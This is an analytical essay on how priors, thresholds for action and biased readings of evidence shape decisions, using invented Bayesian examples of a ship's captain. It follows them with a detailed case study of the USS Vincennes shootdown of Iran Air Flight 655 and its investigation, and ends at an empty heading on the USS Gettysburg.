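The likelihood ratio compares how often the evidence would turn up if the claim were true with how often it would turn up if the claim were false.

The numbers in this example are invented. The captain thinks that 1 in 10 aircraft approaching like this one are hostile, so his odds are 1 to 9. Three members of his crew, each using a different instrument, then report that it looks like a fighter. A hostile aircraft would produce each report four times as often as a harmless one. His odds become

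(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

or about 7 to 1, which is a probability of 88 per cent.

Now suppose all three crew members read the same label on the same track. The captain has only one piece of evidence, so he should multiply by 4 only once, which gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. If he treats the three reports as independent, he will put the probability at 88 per cent, even if he has no prejudice about the aircraft. In real crews, reports are usually only partly independent, because people share some of their instruments and overhear each other.

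A second captain patrols waters where only 1 such aircraft in 1,000 is hostile. He hears three independent reports of the same strength, which raise the odds that the aircraft is hostile to 64 to 999, a probability of about 6 per cent. Both captains have reasoned correctly from the same reports, so their disagreement is not evidence that either is biased.

The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar point about statesmen in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). He argues that Winston Churchill fitted ambiguous information into his own hypotheses rather than examining each Nazi action with an open mind to see whether the appeasers could explain it better. Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis finds that he used evidence in much the same way as Neville Chamberlain. Jervis adds that a view later proved wrong may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the correct one,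 or more.

Bayes' rule takes the captain's starting estimate of 1 in 10 as given, whether or not it was reasonable. The estimate was reasonable if about a tenth of such aircraft had been hostile in the past, or if he had good intelligence of a coming attack, but not if he had forgotten that a transport leaves that airfield every morning. An investigator can check this against records from before the shooting.

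### A low threshold

Two captains can also agree on the probability and act differently. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Firing on a harmless aircraft is a false alarm, with cost F, and holding fire against an attacker is a miss, with cost M. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. The captain should therefore fire when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

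p > F / (F + M)

If a captain considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, his threshold for firing is a 50 per cent chance of attack. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if he considers a miss nine times as bad, and rises to 90 per cent if he considers a false alarm nine times as bad. If he believes the chance of attack is 31 per cent, he would fire only with the 10 per cent threshold. At 88 per cent, he would fire with the 10 or 50 per cent threshold but not with the 90 per cent one. His choice of threshold does not affect what he believes about the aircraft.

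The formula allows only two choices, but a real captain may be able to send a warning, turn the ship or wait another thirty seconds. Waiting is worthwhile if he might learn something in that time that would change his decision, and the aircraft would not yet be too close. To use the formula, he must also weigh the lives of his crew and the lives of strangers on a common scale, and reasonable people will differ on how to do this. His superiors partly make this judgment for him through their orders about when to fire, and events can change it, as the attack on the USS Stark plausibly did for American captains in the Gulf.

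A low threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Jervis describes this trade-off among British officials in the 1930s. The permanent staff of the Foreign Office recognized German aggression sooner than the appeasers did, but he doubts that they were better judges of other countries. People trained to look for threats rarely mistake an aggressor for a peaceful state, but they make the opposite mistake more often. His account doesn't establish whether these officials thought aggression was more likely than the appeasers did or were more worried about missing it, since either would produce the same pattern.

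### A biased reading

*Confirmation bias* is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review of the research included habits as different as asking only questions likely to get a "yes" and remembering only the cases that fit. Another habit, ignoring how likely the evidence would be if the belief were false, is easy to express with Bayes' rule. Suppose a captain notices that an aircraft is flying straight at him, as an attacker would, and treats this as evidence that it is hostile without asking how often a transport on that route would do the same. If a transport would do so just as often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation should not change his mind.

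Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman (1949) tested how expectation affects perception by showing people playing cards for a fraction of a second. Some of the cards had the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People needed 28 milliseconds on average to identify a normal card and 114 to identify a trick one, and some confidently reported a trick card as an ordinary one. Heuer's chapter *Perception* adds that people improved once they knew about the trick cards but remained slower and less accurate with them. He concludes that trying to be objective does not ensure accurate perception.

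This experiment is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Almost every spade anyone has seen is black, so someone who glimpses a spade unclearly should guess that it is black and need a better look before deciding otherwise. Even people who used this strong prior correctly would be slower to identify trick cards.

A later experiment described in the same chapter is harder to explain this way. Bruner and Mary Potter projected blurred pictures of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant, and slowly brought them into focus. People who started watching when the picture was very blurred needed a clearer image to recognize it than people who started later. The longer they had looked at the blur, the clearer the picture had to become. The early starters had seen everything the latecomers saw and more, and extra information should not make people perform worse on average if they use it properly. Heuer's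 explanation is that the early starters formed a guess from the blur and then fitted the clearer images to it.

The captain could do this by counting his prior twice. Suppose he is 88 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile when a fourth report arrives that would be equally likely from a fighter or a transport. The report should not change his estimate. If he reads it as hostile because he already thinks the aircraft is hostile, and then counts it as another 4-to-1 report, he reaches 97 per cent. Jervis warns decision-makers that many events give their beliefs less independent support than they suppose. The Navy's investigators used the term *scenario fulfilment* for a distortion of this kind in the Vincennes case.

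It can be reasonable to doubt a report that contradicts expectations. If an echo sounder shows three metres of water in the middle of the Atlantic, a ship's officer should suspect the sounder. The officer makes a mistake only if he then counts the reading as further evidence that the water is deep.

### How a false belief can strengthen itself

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, modelled what happens when someone repeatedly misreads evidence. Their observer must decide between two possibilities, such as "hostile" and "harmless". He starts undecided and receives independent signals, each of which points to the truth with probability θ > ½. Once he leans one way, he misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability q, but he always reads supporting signals correctly. He doesn't know about his bias, and he applies Bayes' rule to what he thinks he saw.

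Suppose the aircraft is harmless but he leans towards "hostile". He can receive apparent support for his false belief in two ways. The signal may really point to "hostile", which happens with probability 1 − θ. Or it may point to "harmless" and he may misread it, which happens with probability θq. His belief tends to grow stronger when these add up to more than one half:

(1 − θ) + θq > 1/2

Moving the terms without q to the right and dividing by θ gives

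q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

If the signals are right three quarters of the time (θ = 0.75), the limit is one third. An observer who misreads a fifth of the contrary signals sees apparent support 40 per cent of the time, so the evidence tends to correct him. If he misreads half of them, he sees apparent support 62.5 per cent of the time, even though most of the signals contradict him. Weaker evidence lowers the limit, from about 44 per cent when θ is 0.9 to about 17 per cent when θ is 0.6.

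An observer with a false belief can still correct it through a lucky run of signals that he reads correctly. With θ at 0.75 and q at one half, the chance that he ends up ever more certain of the wrong answer is about 13 per cent, however many signals he receives. An observer who read every signal correctly would almost certainly reach the truth eventually.

Rabin and Schrag also show that an observer may favour a possibility that is probably wrong. With the same values, suppose he thinks he has seen three signals for "hostile" followed by two for "harmless". Each signal multiplies or divides his odds by 3, so he ends at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent for "hostile". Someone who knew about his bias would count the first signal fully, because the observer was undecided when he read it. Once he favours "hostile", he would think he saw support for it 87.5 per cent of the time if the aircraft were hostile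 and 62.5 per cent of the time if it were harmless, so the second and third signals each multiply the odds by only 1.4. The two contrary signals keep their full weight because he never misreads in that direction. The correct odds are 3 × 1.4 × 1.4 ÷ 3 ÷ 3, or about 0.65, which is a probability of about 40 per cent.

This is a useful model of how bias could work, but nobody has measured q in a combat information center. The model also keeps q constant, while Jervis expects a belief to have more influence when the data are ambiguous and the person is confident. If q rises with confidence, an observer who has been wrong for a long time will find it harder to correct the mistaken belief than the model suggests. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found some experimental support for the general idea among people choosing financial advisers. First impressions affected what clients would pay, and the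 results fit models in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they believe.

People may misread signals more easily when they read them one at a time, as the model's observer does. Jervis suggests that people can explain away contradictory information more easily when it arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once. Heuer quotes an official review of American intelligence before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which found that analysts often compared the day's reports with the previous day's instead of looking at the accumulated evidence.

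### Frames and fixation

Bayes' rule and Rabin and Schrag's model both start with a list of possibilities and signals that bear on them. An officer at sea has to work out what the possibilities are and which of the hundreds of things on his screens count as signals. Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman describe in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006) how people trying to understand events begin with a *frame*, however minimal, such as a story, a map or a script. The frame determines what people treat as data, and the data they find can change the frame.

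According to *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, this "data/frame" account explains how people can understand a situation from a few cues, or "anchors". An aircraft that leaves a military airfield, turns towards the ship and ignores the radio could suggest an attack. The captain then looks for other signs of an attack, such as a descent or a targeting radar, and pays less attention to the time of day. If he had started with the frame "scheduled flight", he would have looked at the clock first. When something doesn't fit the frame, he can explain it away, or he can add to the frame, compare it with another or replace it.

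The account of frames came from studies of people at work rather than from probability theory. Phillips, a researcher at Klein's company, lists incidents from navigation, nursing and the operation of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. She also reports that people got better at making sense of an ambush, and attributes this to a richer mental model of the operation. This implies that better frames help more than having none. But the account does not specify how much contrary evidence should make someone abandon a frame, so an investigator cannot use it alone to show that a crew kept one too long.

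Véronique De Keyser and David Woods (1990) studied *fixation errors*, in which people fail to revise an assessment as the situation changes, even if it was reasonable at first. Some crews keep returning to one explanation, some try many but never consider the right one, and some go on believing that nothing is wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty fit the last description, and the Greeneville's captain, who was confident before the collision, may fit it too.

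Bayes' rule cannot help a crew that never considers the right explanation, because it cannot raise the probability of an explanation that is not on the crew's list. Jervis distinguishes three reasons why people may fail to recognize something. They may have no concept of it, know the concept but think nothing real corresponds to it, or accept that it exists but not believe they are facing it now. British leaders in the 1930s knew from Napoleon's example that rulers with unlimited ambitions existed, but they didn't think Hitler was one. Jervis expects a missing concept to take the most mental reorganization to correct. It may not take the longest, though, because someone facing something wholly new may respond so badly that he soon realizes his mistake.

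### Is a mind set a defect?

The psychologist Richard Nisbett told Congress that the captain and crew of the Vincennes suffered from "expectancy bias". McCabe (2014), in *How Missed Details Led to the USS Vincennes Incident*, goes further and objects to their having any theory of the situation. She argues that evidence comes from the world, and that the outcome would have been very different if they had put their theories aside and paid more attention to the radar.

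People can't follow this advice literally. In Jervis's example, a nearby golf ball and a distant basketball can produce the same image for an observer with one eye closed. Without other clues, he needs some expectation about size or distance to tell what he is looking at. A radar echo has the same limitation. McCabe herself says the radar would have shown whether the aircraft was in civilian airspace and therefore likely to be harmless. That is a good inference, but it relies on a theory about which aircraft fly where.

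Heuer considers mind sets unavoidable, and neither good nor bad. He thinks analysts become more objective by stating their assumptions so that others can challenge them. Expectations are also usually right. The CIA's *Combating Mindset* notes that the odds favour judging that most stable countries will remain stable. If one of 50 countries has a revolution, a forecaster who predicts "no revolution" for all of them will be right 98 per cent of the time but will miss the one event he was needed to predict.

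The same trade-off exists in science. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that one of his stars had moved. It was Neptune, but he missed the discovery because he knew that stars do not shift like that, so he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. But an astronomer who gave up his theories after every odd measurement would keep being misled by faulty instruments. Jervis thinks that changing one's mind too readily can be as bad as changing it too slowly, although he believes people more often change it too slowly.

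This last claim is plausible but hard to establish from history, because historians write more about stubborn leaders who brought disaster than about those who were right. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In Ward Edwards' experiments of the 1960s, people drew chips from a bag that was either mostly red or mostly blue, and they changed their estimates much less than Bayes' rule required. But Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1973) found that people ignored a prior they had been given when guessing whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer. Their answers were almost the same whether they had heard that 30 per cent of the group were engineers or 70 per cent.

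A strong prior is therefore not a defect in itself, even when the result is terrible. A captain who fires whenever he correctly believes there is an 88 per cent chance of attack will be wrong about one time in eight, and may then kill a planeload of people without any error of reasoning. A low threshold for firing may be a wrong judgment about whose lives to risk, but calling it a bias hides that judgment and the superiors who may have made it. A biased reading of the evidence is a defect even when the aircraft turns out to be hostile.

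### Telling the three effects apart

An investigator needs to know what the captain saw, believed and feared, preferably from recordings made before the outcome was known.

| | What the captain reports seeing | How likely he thinks an attack is | What could have changed his action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | What the instruments show | As likely as his prior and the reports justify | Better information beforehand, such as a flight schedule |
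| Biased reading | Something closer to his expectation than the instruments show | More likely than the true readings justify | A correct reading from someone who did not expect an attack |
| Low threshold | What the instruments show | Possibly quite unlikely | More time, or a ship that could survive a hit |

Misreading a number doesn't by itself prove bias, because the display may be confusing or the person may be looking at the wrong track. The case for bias is stronger if several errors all lean towards what the crew expected, and stronger still if people with no reason to expect an attack read the same display correctly. In a simulator, an experimenter can also give two crews the same independent reports in opposite orders. Bayes' rule gives the same final probability in both orders, but crews that fit later reports to their first impressions will tend to reach different answers from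 each other.

The effects can also influence each other. Jervis describes a debate in Finland in 1939 over a Soviet demand for a military base. Finns who thought that giving in would have grave consequences also believed that the Soviet Union would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought a concession would do little harm believed the Soviets would fight. The harm a concession would do has little to do with whether the other side is bluffing, so Jervis suspects that people held these beliefs together partly because it was psychologically comfortable. A captain who dreads a missile hit may similarly come to think that a hit is more likely, so that his fear changes both his threshold and his belief.

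On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots strongly expected that no friendly aircraft would be in the zone before them, which was reasonable given their orders. When the lead pilot reported a radar contact, a controller aboard their radar aircraft replied "hits there", meaning that its radar showed a return in the same place. According to a study by Scott Snook, cited in Holt's *Sensemaking Revisited*, hearing this phrase in a no-fly zone framed the situation for the pilots and cued their response.

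The lead pilot then flew past the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman also flew past and radioed "tally two". The leader took this as confirmation, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The leader had counted one identification as two, as the captain did with his three voices. Fear of a miss explains little here, because the helicopters were not threatening the fighters and the pilots had time for another look.

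It is harder to say whether the leader's expectation distorted what he saw. He passed the Black Hawks quickly, and their external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds, so a pilot with no expectations might have made the same mistake. To find out, experimenters would have to show the same brief view to pilots who expected friendly helicopters and to pilots with no particular expectation, then compare how often each group saw Hinds.

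## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus A300 had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, and was climbing on its regular route to Dubai. The ship's crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The ship's computers recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder replies, along with many of the buttons the crew pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation and compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. His report, with comments by two of his superiors, makes up the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It is the main public source on the seven minutes between take-off and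 impact.

### What the crew expected

The United States began escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi fighter hit the USS Stark that May, the Pentagon revised its rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a captain may fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on Fogarty's report that under the new rules commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The Stark's captain had lost his command, so other captains also knew they could lose theirs if they hesitated.

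Fogarty lists the 1987 Iraqi attack on the Stark among the considerations behind the decision to fire made by Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes. The attack is not among the reasons Fogarty took from Rogers's own testimony, so its influence is plausible but unproven. Because the attacker was Iraqi, captains could learn little from the attack about what Iran would do. It more likely lowered their threshold for firing.

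The Vincennes crew had other reasons to expect an Iranian attack. On 18 April 1988, US and Iranian forces fought in the Gulf, and Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during the battle. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas. US intelligence warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft.

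That last figure could easily mislead a crew, because ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in Oman. Bandar Abbas served both airlines and the air force. An F-14 patrol had flown from there on each of the previous eight days, and Flight 655 left for Dubai twice a week, so an aircraft taking off on a Sunday morning could reasonably be either. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been five months earlier, so an F-14 was much more likely to be on patrol than about to attack.

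The fleet's orders made it hard for an aircraft to appear harmless. Crews had to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Under the same orders, the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a boat or aircraft that behaved normally until the last moment. A captain who took this literally could not be reassured by an aircraft that behaved like an airliner.

### How the ship displayed an aircraft

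The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis can track many aircraft at long range but cannot identify their type. The ship's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size from its echo, so they could not distinguish an airliner from a much smaller fighter that way.

To identify aircraft, the crew relied partly on transponders, which answer a ship's radio query with a code. The queries come in several formats, also called "modes", though these are not the machine states discussed earlier:

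- Mode II is for military aircraft. Iranian F-14s had used Mode II code 1100.
- Mode III is for both civilian and military aircraft. The tower at Bandar Abbas gave Flight 655 the Mode III code 6760.
- Mode C reports the aircraft's altitude.
- Mode IV is encrypted and identifies friendly military aircraft.

A Mode III reply doesn't rule out a fighter, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent Mode III replies while following airline routes. A Mode II reply is strong evidence against an airliner, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could send one.

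In the combat information center (CIC), Rogers sat in front of large screens that displayed each track's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. To see the altitude, an operator had to select the track and read a number on a smaller display. A separate indicator displayed transponder replies from one patch of sky. The patch did not follow a selected aircraft as it moved, so the operator had to move it by hand.

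Rogers had rearranged his team for the Gulf. An experienced officer beside him, here called the air adviser, watched the air picture and spoke to headquarters in Bahrain by radio. The ship's air-defence coordinator, who would normally have checked reports about aircraft, was inexperienced and now did little more than operate a console. Under them, an information coordinator kept the tracks up to date and an identification supervisor tried to identify each one.

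### Seven minutes

At about 7:00 Iranian time, the frigate Elmer Montgomery reported Iranian gunboats near a Pakistani merchant ship, and a commander sent the Vincennes north to investigate. At 9:45 its helicopter reported gunfire from some of the boats, so the two ships headed for them at high speed. Rogers asked permission to fire at 10:09. Headquarters asked him to verify that the boats weren't leaving, and he replied that they were approaching. Both ships opened fire at 10:13.

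Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as his orders required. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, which listed the flight for 9:50, but did not realize that the aircraft was Flight 655. John Barry and Roger Charles of *Newsweek* later wrote that the Gulf's four time zones had apparently confused him.

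At about 10:20 the supervisor announced a Mode II reply with code 1100 and a "possible F-14". Many of the crew heard him, and someone added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screen. The tapes contain only Mode III code 6760 for the airliner. Fogarty found that the supervisor had selected the airliner at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, while his indicator stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply. This explanation fits the tapes, but nobody has identified the aircraft.

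In the same minute, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment around the CIC.

At 10:21 the air adviser told headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned. Headquarters agreed but told him to warn the plane first. Another officer in the CIC, who had noticed the plane's altitude rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

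The aircraft was 20 miles from the ship at 10:22, but Rogers held his fire because it had not switched on any radar that would suggest an attack. In the next minute, when the aircraft was somewhere between 15 and 12 miles away, the information coordinator reported that its altitude was falling. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds later. The air-defence coordinator pressed the wrong buttons several times, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The first missile launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, at 13,500 feet and eight miles from the ship.

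The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, with her own radar on the same aircraft.

| Time | On the Vincennes's tapes | In the Vincennes's CIC | On the Sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, climbing, Mode III | Mode II reply, "possible F-14" | An operator sees it climb to 5,000 feet |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles, climbing, Mode III | "F-14" reported to headquarters; one officer suggests an airliner | Two of the crew judge it a civilian "Haj" flight |
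| 10:22 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, climbing, Mode III | One operator later recalls saying that it was descending | An observer sees it still climbing |
| 10:23 | 12,000 feet at 14 miles, climbing, Mode III | The information coordinator reports a descent | The captain notes 11,000 feet and judges it no threat |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, climbing, Mode III | Several later recall 7,000 to 8,000 feet | – |

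The airliner answered none of the nine radio warnings. Five were on a military distress frequency that airliners don't monitor. The other four, the last from the Sides, were on the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to that frequency, because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. Even if they were listening, they might not have known that a call to an "unknown aircraft" was meant for them. Their silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility. In its briefing for arriving ships, the Navy cautioned that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency.

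### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which a person unconsciously distorts data to fit a scenario he already believes. On this view, the information coordinator was certain he was tracking an F-14, and stress and fatigue helped him reject data that did not fit. He had queried the transponder again after the Mode II report and received only Mode III, but he kept calling the aircraft an F-14 and was shouting his reports by the end.

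The idea explains why the errors were in the same direction, but not how a man looking at a rising number reported a falling one. Without that explanation, the term may be only a name for the mistake. The medical team also arrived after the formal hearings had closed.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator made a simpler mistake and confused range with altitude. The coordinator's figures are consistent with this. He recalled 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which is roughly right, then no change until 11 miles, then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, put the reported descent at 1,000 feet per mile. A person who read a range of "10" as 10,000 feet and "9" as 9,000 would report that same rate. The match is suggestive, but the figures come from memory, and the mistake would not explain why nobody corrected him.

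The crew's false memories of a descent may also have formed partly after the launch. The ship's air controller supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The tapes show it at that position 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. Recordings of what the crew said before the launch would help, but the list of circuits the ship taped does not include the internal one the coordinator spoke on.

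The ship's taped radio warnings show that the crew read the aircraft's altitude correctly for several minutes. They gave it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, all close to the computer's values. The altitudes in the warnings kept increasing until the aircraft was 20 miles away.

### Track number 4474

Rogers's 1992 memoir *Storm Center* and Dotterway's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992) pointed to a different source of error, a reused track number. The Vincennes first filed the airliner as track 4474, while the Sides filed it as 4131. Their data link matched the two reports, and both ships then used 4131. At 10:21 the British destroyer Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles away. If Rogers or one of his crew still thought of the airliner as 4474 and asked what 4474 was doing, a colleague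 could have correctly described the strike aircraft instead.

The tapes provide some support. At about 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474, an aircraft flying at 448 knots, for five seconds. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner descending at 445 knots, although it never flew faster than about 385 knots before impact.

Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred because no two aircraft held the track number 4131 at the same time. The argument concerns two aircraft that held the number 4474 one after the other, so his finding doesn't address it.

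There are stronger objections to the reused track number as an explanation. It can't explain why the crew first thought they had an F-14, because the Mode II report came before the Manchester joined the link. The Department of Defense report also contains no evidence that anyone asked about 4474. And the information coordinator recalled calling out range and altitude once a mile as the aircraft approached, whereas the other aircraft was about 110 miles away. A true answer about 4474 might have first suggested a fast, descending aircraft, but it can't account for all the coordinator's reports.

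### Displays and organization

Crowe recommended putting vital data on the large screen, so that a captain and his main assistants would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted the Navy to look into marking aircraft on that screen as ascending or descending. Fogarty wanted the transponder indicator to follow the selected aircraft automatically. The display drew the airliner's route as a single line, slightly out of place, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre line.

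Psychologists testified to a House panel in October 1988 about the human factors in the shootdown. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) treats it as a failure to control a complex, large-scale military system, and much of Fogarty's evidence supports looking beyond individuals. So many people had joined the internal voice circuit that it was hard to get a message across. Headquarters first sent ships an airline schedule only five days before the shootdown. The ship had one radio for civilian frequencies, and changing its preset channels could take an hour or more, so the crew could not easily listen to air traffic control.

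Training may have mattered too. On the way to the Gulf, the Vincennes crew practised against 17 attacking aircraft in the Philippines, with ordinary air traffic nearby. They told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, which airliners do not have, so the exercise gave them little practice at recognizing an airliner. They also missed two exercises designed for ships going to the Gulf because the Navy sent the ship there early.

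These arrangements better explain why a wrong report could reach Rogers unchecked than why it was wrong. The air adviser had a working altitude display in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crist thought a quick look at the display would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing.

### An aggressive captain?

David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, wrote in the Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1989 that the shootdown was the climax of Rogers's aggressiveness, which he had first seen about a month earlier. David Evans, a retired Marine officer, also criticized Rogers's conduct in the same magazine in 1993. On this view, Rogers had little time to assess the airliner because he had sought a fight with small boats.

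Fogarty's findings partly support this. Headquarters had wanted to be sure that the boats weren't leaving, and the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. But Fogarty judged that Rogers had applied the rules correctly, because they allowed a captain to pursue attackers who remained a threat. He also accepted that the boats had fired first, at the helicopter.

Aggressiveness could explain why the ship was fighting at 10:17, and therefore why its captain was distracted. It doesn't explain the misreported altitude or the Mode II reply, which came from subordinates. It also fits poorly with Rogers's decision to wait at 20 miles, even though he had permission to fire and his adviser was asking him to. Carlson was in a good position to compare the two ships, but he wrote after he knew which captain had been right.

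### Would correct reports have saved the airliner?

The psychologist Gary Klein, who helped develop the data/frame account of sensemaking, argued in *Sources of Power* (1998) that the crew's story was reasonable given the information they had. Crowe went further. He did not think the false Mode II reply or the false descent was critical, and he attributed the decision to six problems that Rogers could not control:

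- the fight with the boats
- the aircraft's take-off from a military airfield
- its course straight towards the ship
- its lack of identifying radar signals
- its silence
- the shortage of time

An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas for Dubai during that fight could have presented all six problems even if every report about it had been correct. If Crowe was right, Flight 655 was in grave danger as soon as it took off, and the most important questions are who let the ship fight beneath an airway and who let the airliner take off. Crowe blamed Iran for both. But under the American orders, a captain also had to treat normal behaviour as a possible disguise, and had few ways to decide that an approaching aircraft was harmless.

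Fogarty and Crist gave the errors more weight. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data, and that altitude was one of the best signs of harmless intent. Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Rogers did change his mind between 20 and 10 miles, and the reported descent was new information. But his missiles would also become less effective inside 10 miles, so the approaching deadline alone might have led him to fire, and the evidence doesn't show whether the report made a difference.

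The crew of the Sides had a less clear picture of the aircraft than is often claimed. Two men identified it as a civilian flight from its altitude and Mode III code and told the officer in charge of the CIC, who did not remember hearing them. Carlson judged that the aircraft was no threat because it would pass well clear of the Sides, had no radar on and resembled earlier flights, and because F-14s were poor at attacking ships. Most of these reasons would apply to a fighter too. Carlson could be relaxed because the aircraft was not flying towards him, but his judgement shows that even an officer who had heard "F-14" did not have to conclude that he faced an attack.

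The explanations are compatible in places, and each covers a different part of the event.

| Explanation | What it explains best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario fulfilment | Why the errors favoured "F-14" | How anyone misread a rising altitude |
| The reused track number | A remembered speed close to another aircraft's | The Mode II reply and the repeated reports |
| Design and organization | Why nobody caught the errors | Why the coordinator made his |
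| The captain's aggressiveness | The fight and the lack of time | The false reports, and his wait at 20 miles |
| A reasonable story | Why the crew could believe in a fighter | Why correct data on the ship did not change it |

### Too much trust in the machine?

Aegis had the correct altitude and civilian code throughout, but the men who decided to fire did not use this information. Rogers relied on his air adviser, who relied on the information coordinator. They put too much trust in colleagues rather than in the machine, so this was partly a case of operators not following automation that was right.

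The transponder indicator showed a Mode II reply that was probably genuine but came from a different aircraft, and the identification supervisor attributed it to the airliner. He trusted the indicator without remembering where it was pointed, which was either a faulty mental model or a lapse of attention. Better knowledge of the indicator's limits would have helped more than general suspicion of computers.

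There is clearer evidence of excessive trust in automation in Bahrain. According to Fogarty, the commander there agreed to the engagement partly because he was confident in the capability of Aegis. He had no working data link and could not see the track himself. He was relying on conclusions the crew reported by radio, and the reputation of their equipment made those conclusions seem more reliable than they were.

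### Washington and Tehran explain the shootdown

The crew's mistaken picture of the aircraft persisted after they shot it down. At 10:49, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. More than nine hours after the shootdown, the ship's written report still described an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and sending Mode II.

Crowe gave the first public account on television that day. He said the airliner had been outside its corridor, flying at about 450 knots and descending. All three statements were false. John Buche, an American diplomat who saw the broadcast, recalled that the government was in "full damage-control mode" (ADST, *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655*, 2014).

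Crowe may not have been lying. He had the report from the ship, but analysts did not receive its tapes until 6 July. Still, he publicly presented the crew's beliefs as facts about the aircraft when officials had strong reasons to want them to be true. The Pentagon corrected the main errors when it released Fogarty's findings in August. The ship's presence in Iranian waters became widely known only in 1992, when *Newsweek* and ABC News reported it, and secrecy explains that delay better than a mind set does.

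Iran had good evidence that the first American account was false. Shortly before the missiles hit, the pilot had reported to Bandar Abbas that he was passing 12,000 feet, and his route was normal. Iranian officials called the shootdown deliberate and argued that a cruiser with such advanced radar could not have mistaken an airliner for a fighter. They overestimated the ship's Aegis system, because tracking an aircraft well does not identify it. They were also already strongly inclined to believe the attack was deliberate, because the United States was helping Iraq and had fought Iran's navy in April.

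Later American decisions were easy to fit into the same story. Crowe wrote that Iran bore the principal responsibility. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, ordered Crist to withdraw the one administrative censure he had reported, according to a memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), another copy of Fogarty's report. In 1990 the Navy gave Rogers a medal for his service in command. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million under a 1996 settlement without accepting legal liability. According to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran's government still maintains that the Americans shot the aircraft down recklessly after provoking its forces. Recklessness is easier to argue than intent because it does not require that anyone on the Vincennes knew the aircraft was an airliner.

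### The USS Gettysburg

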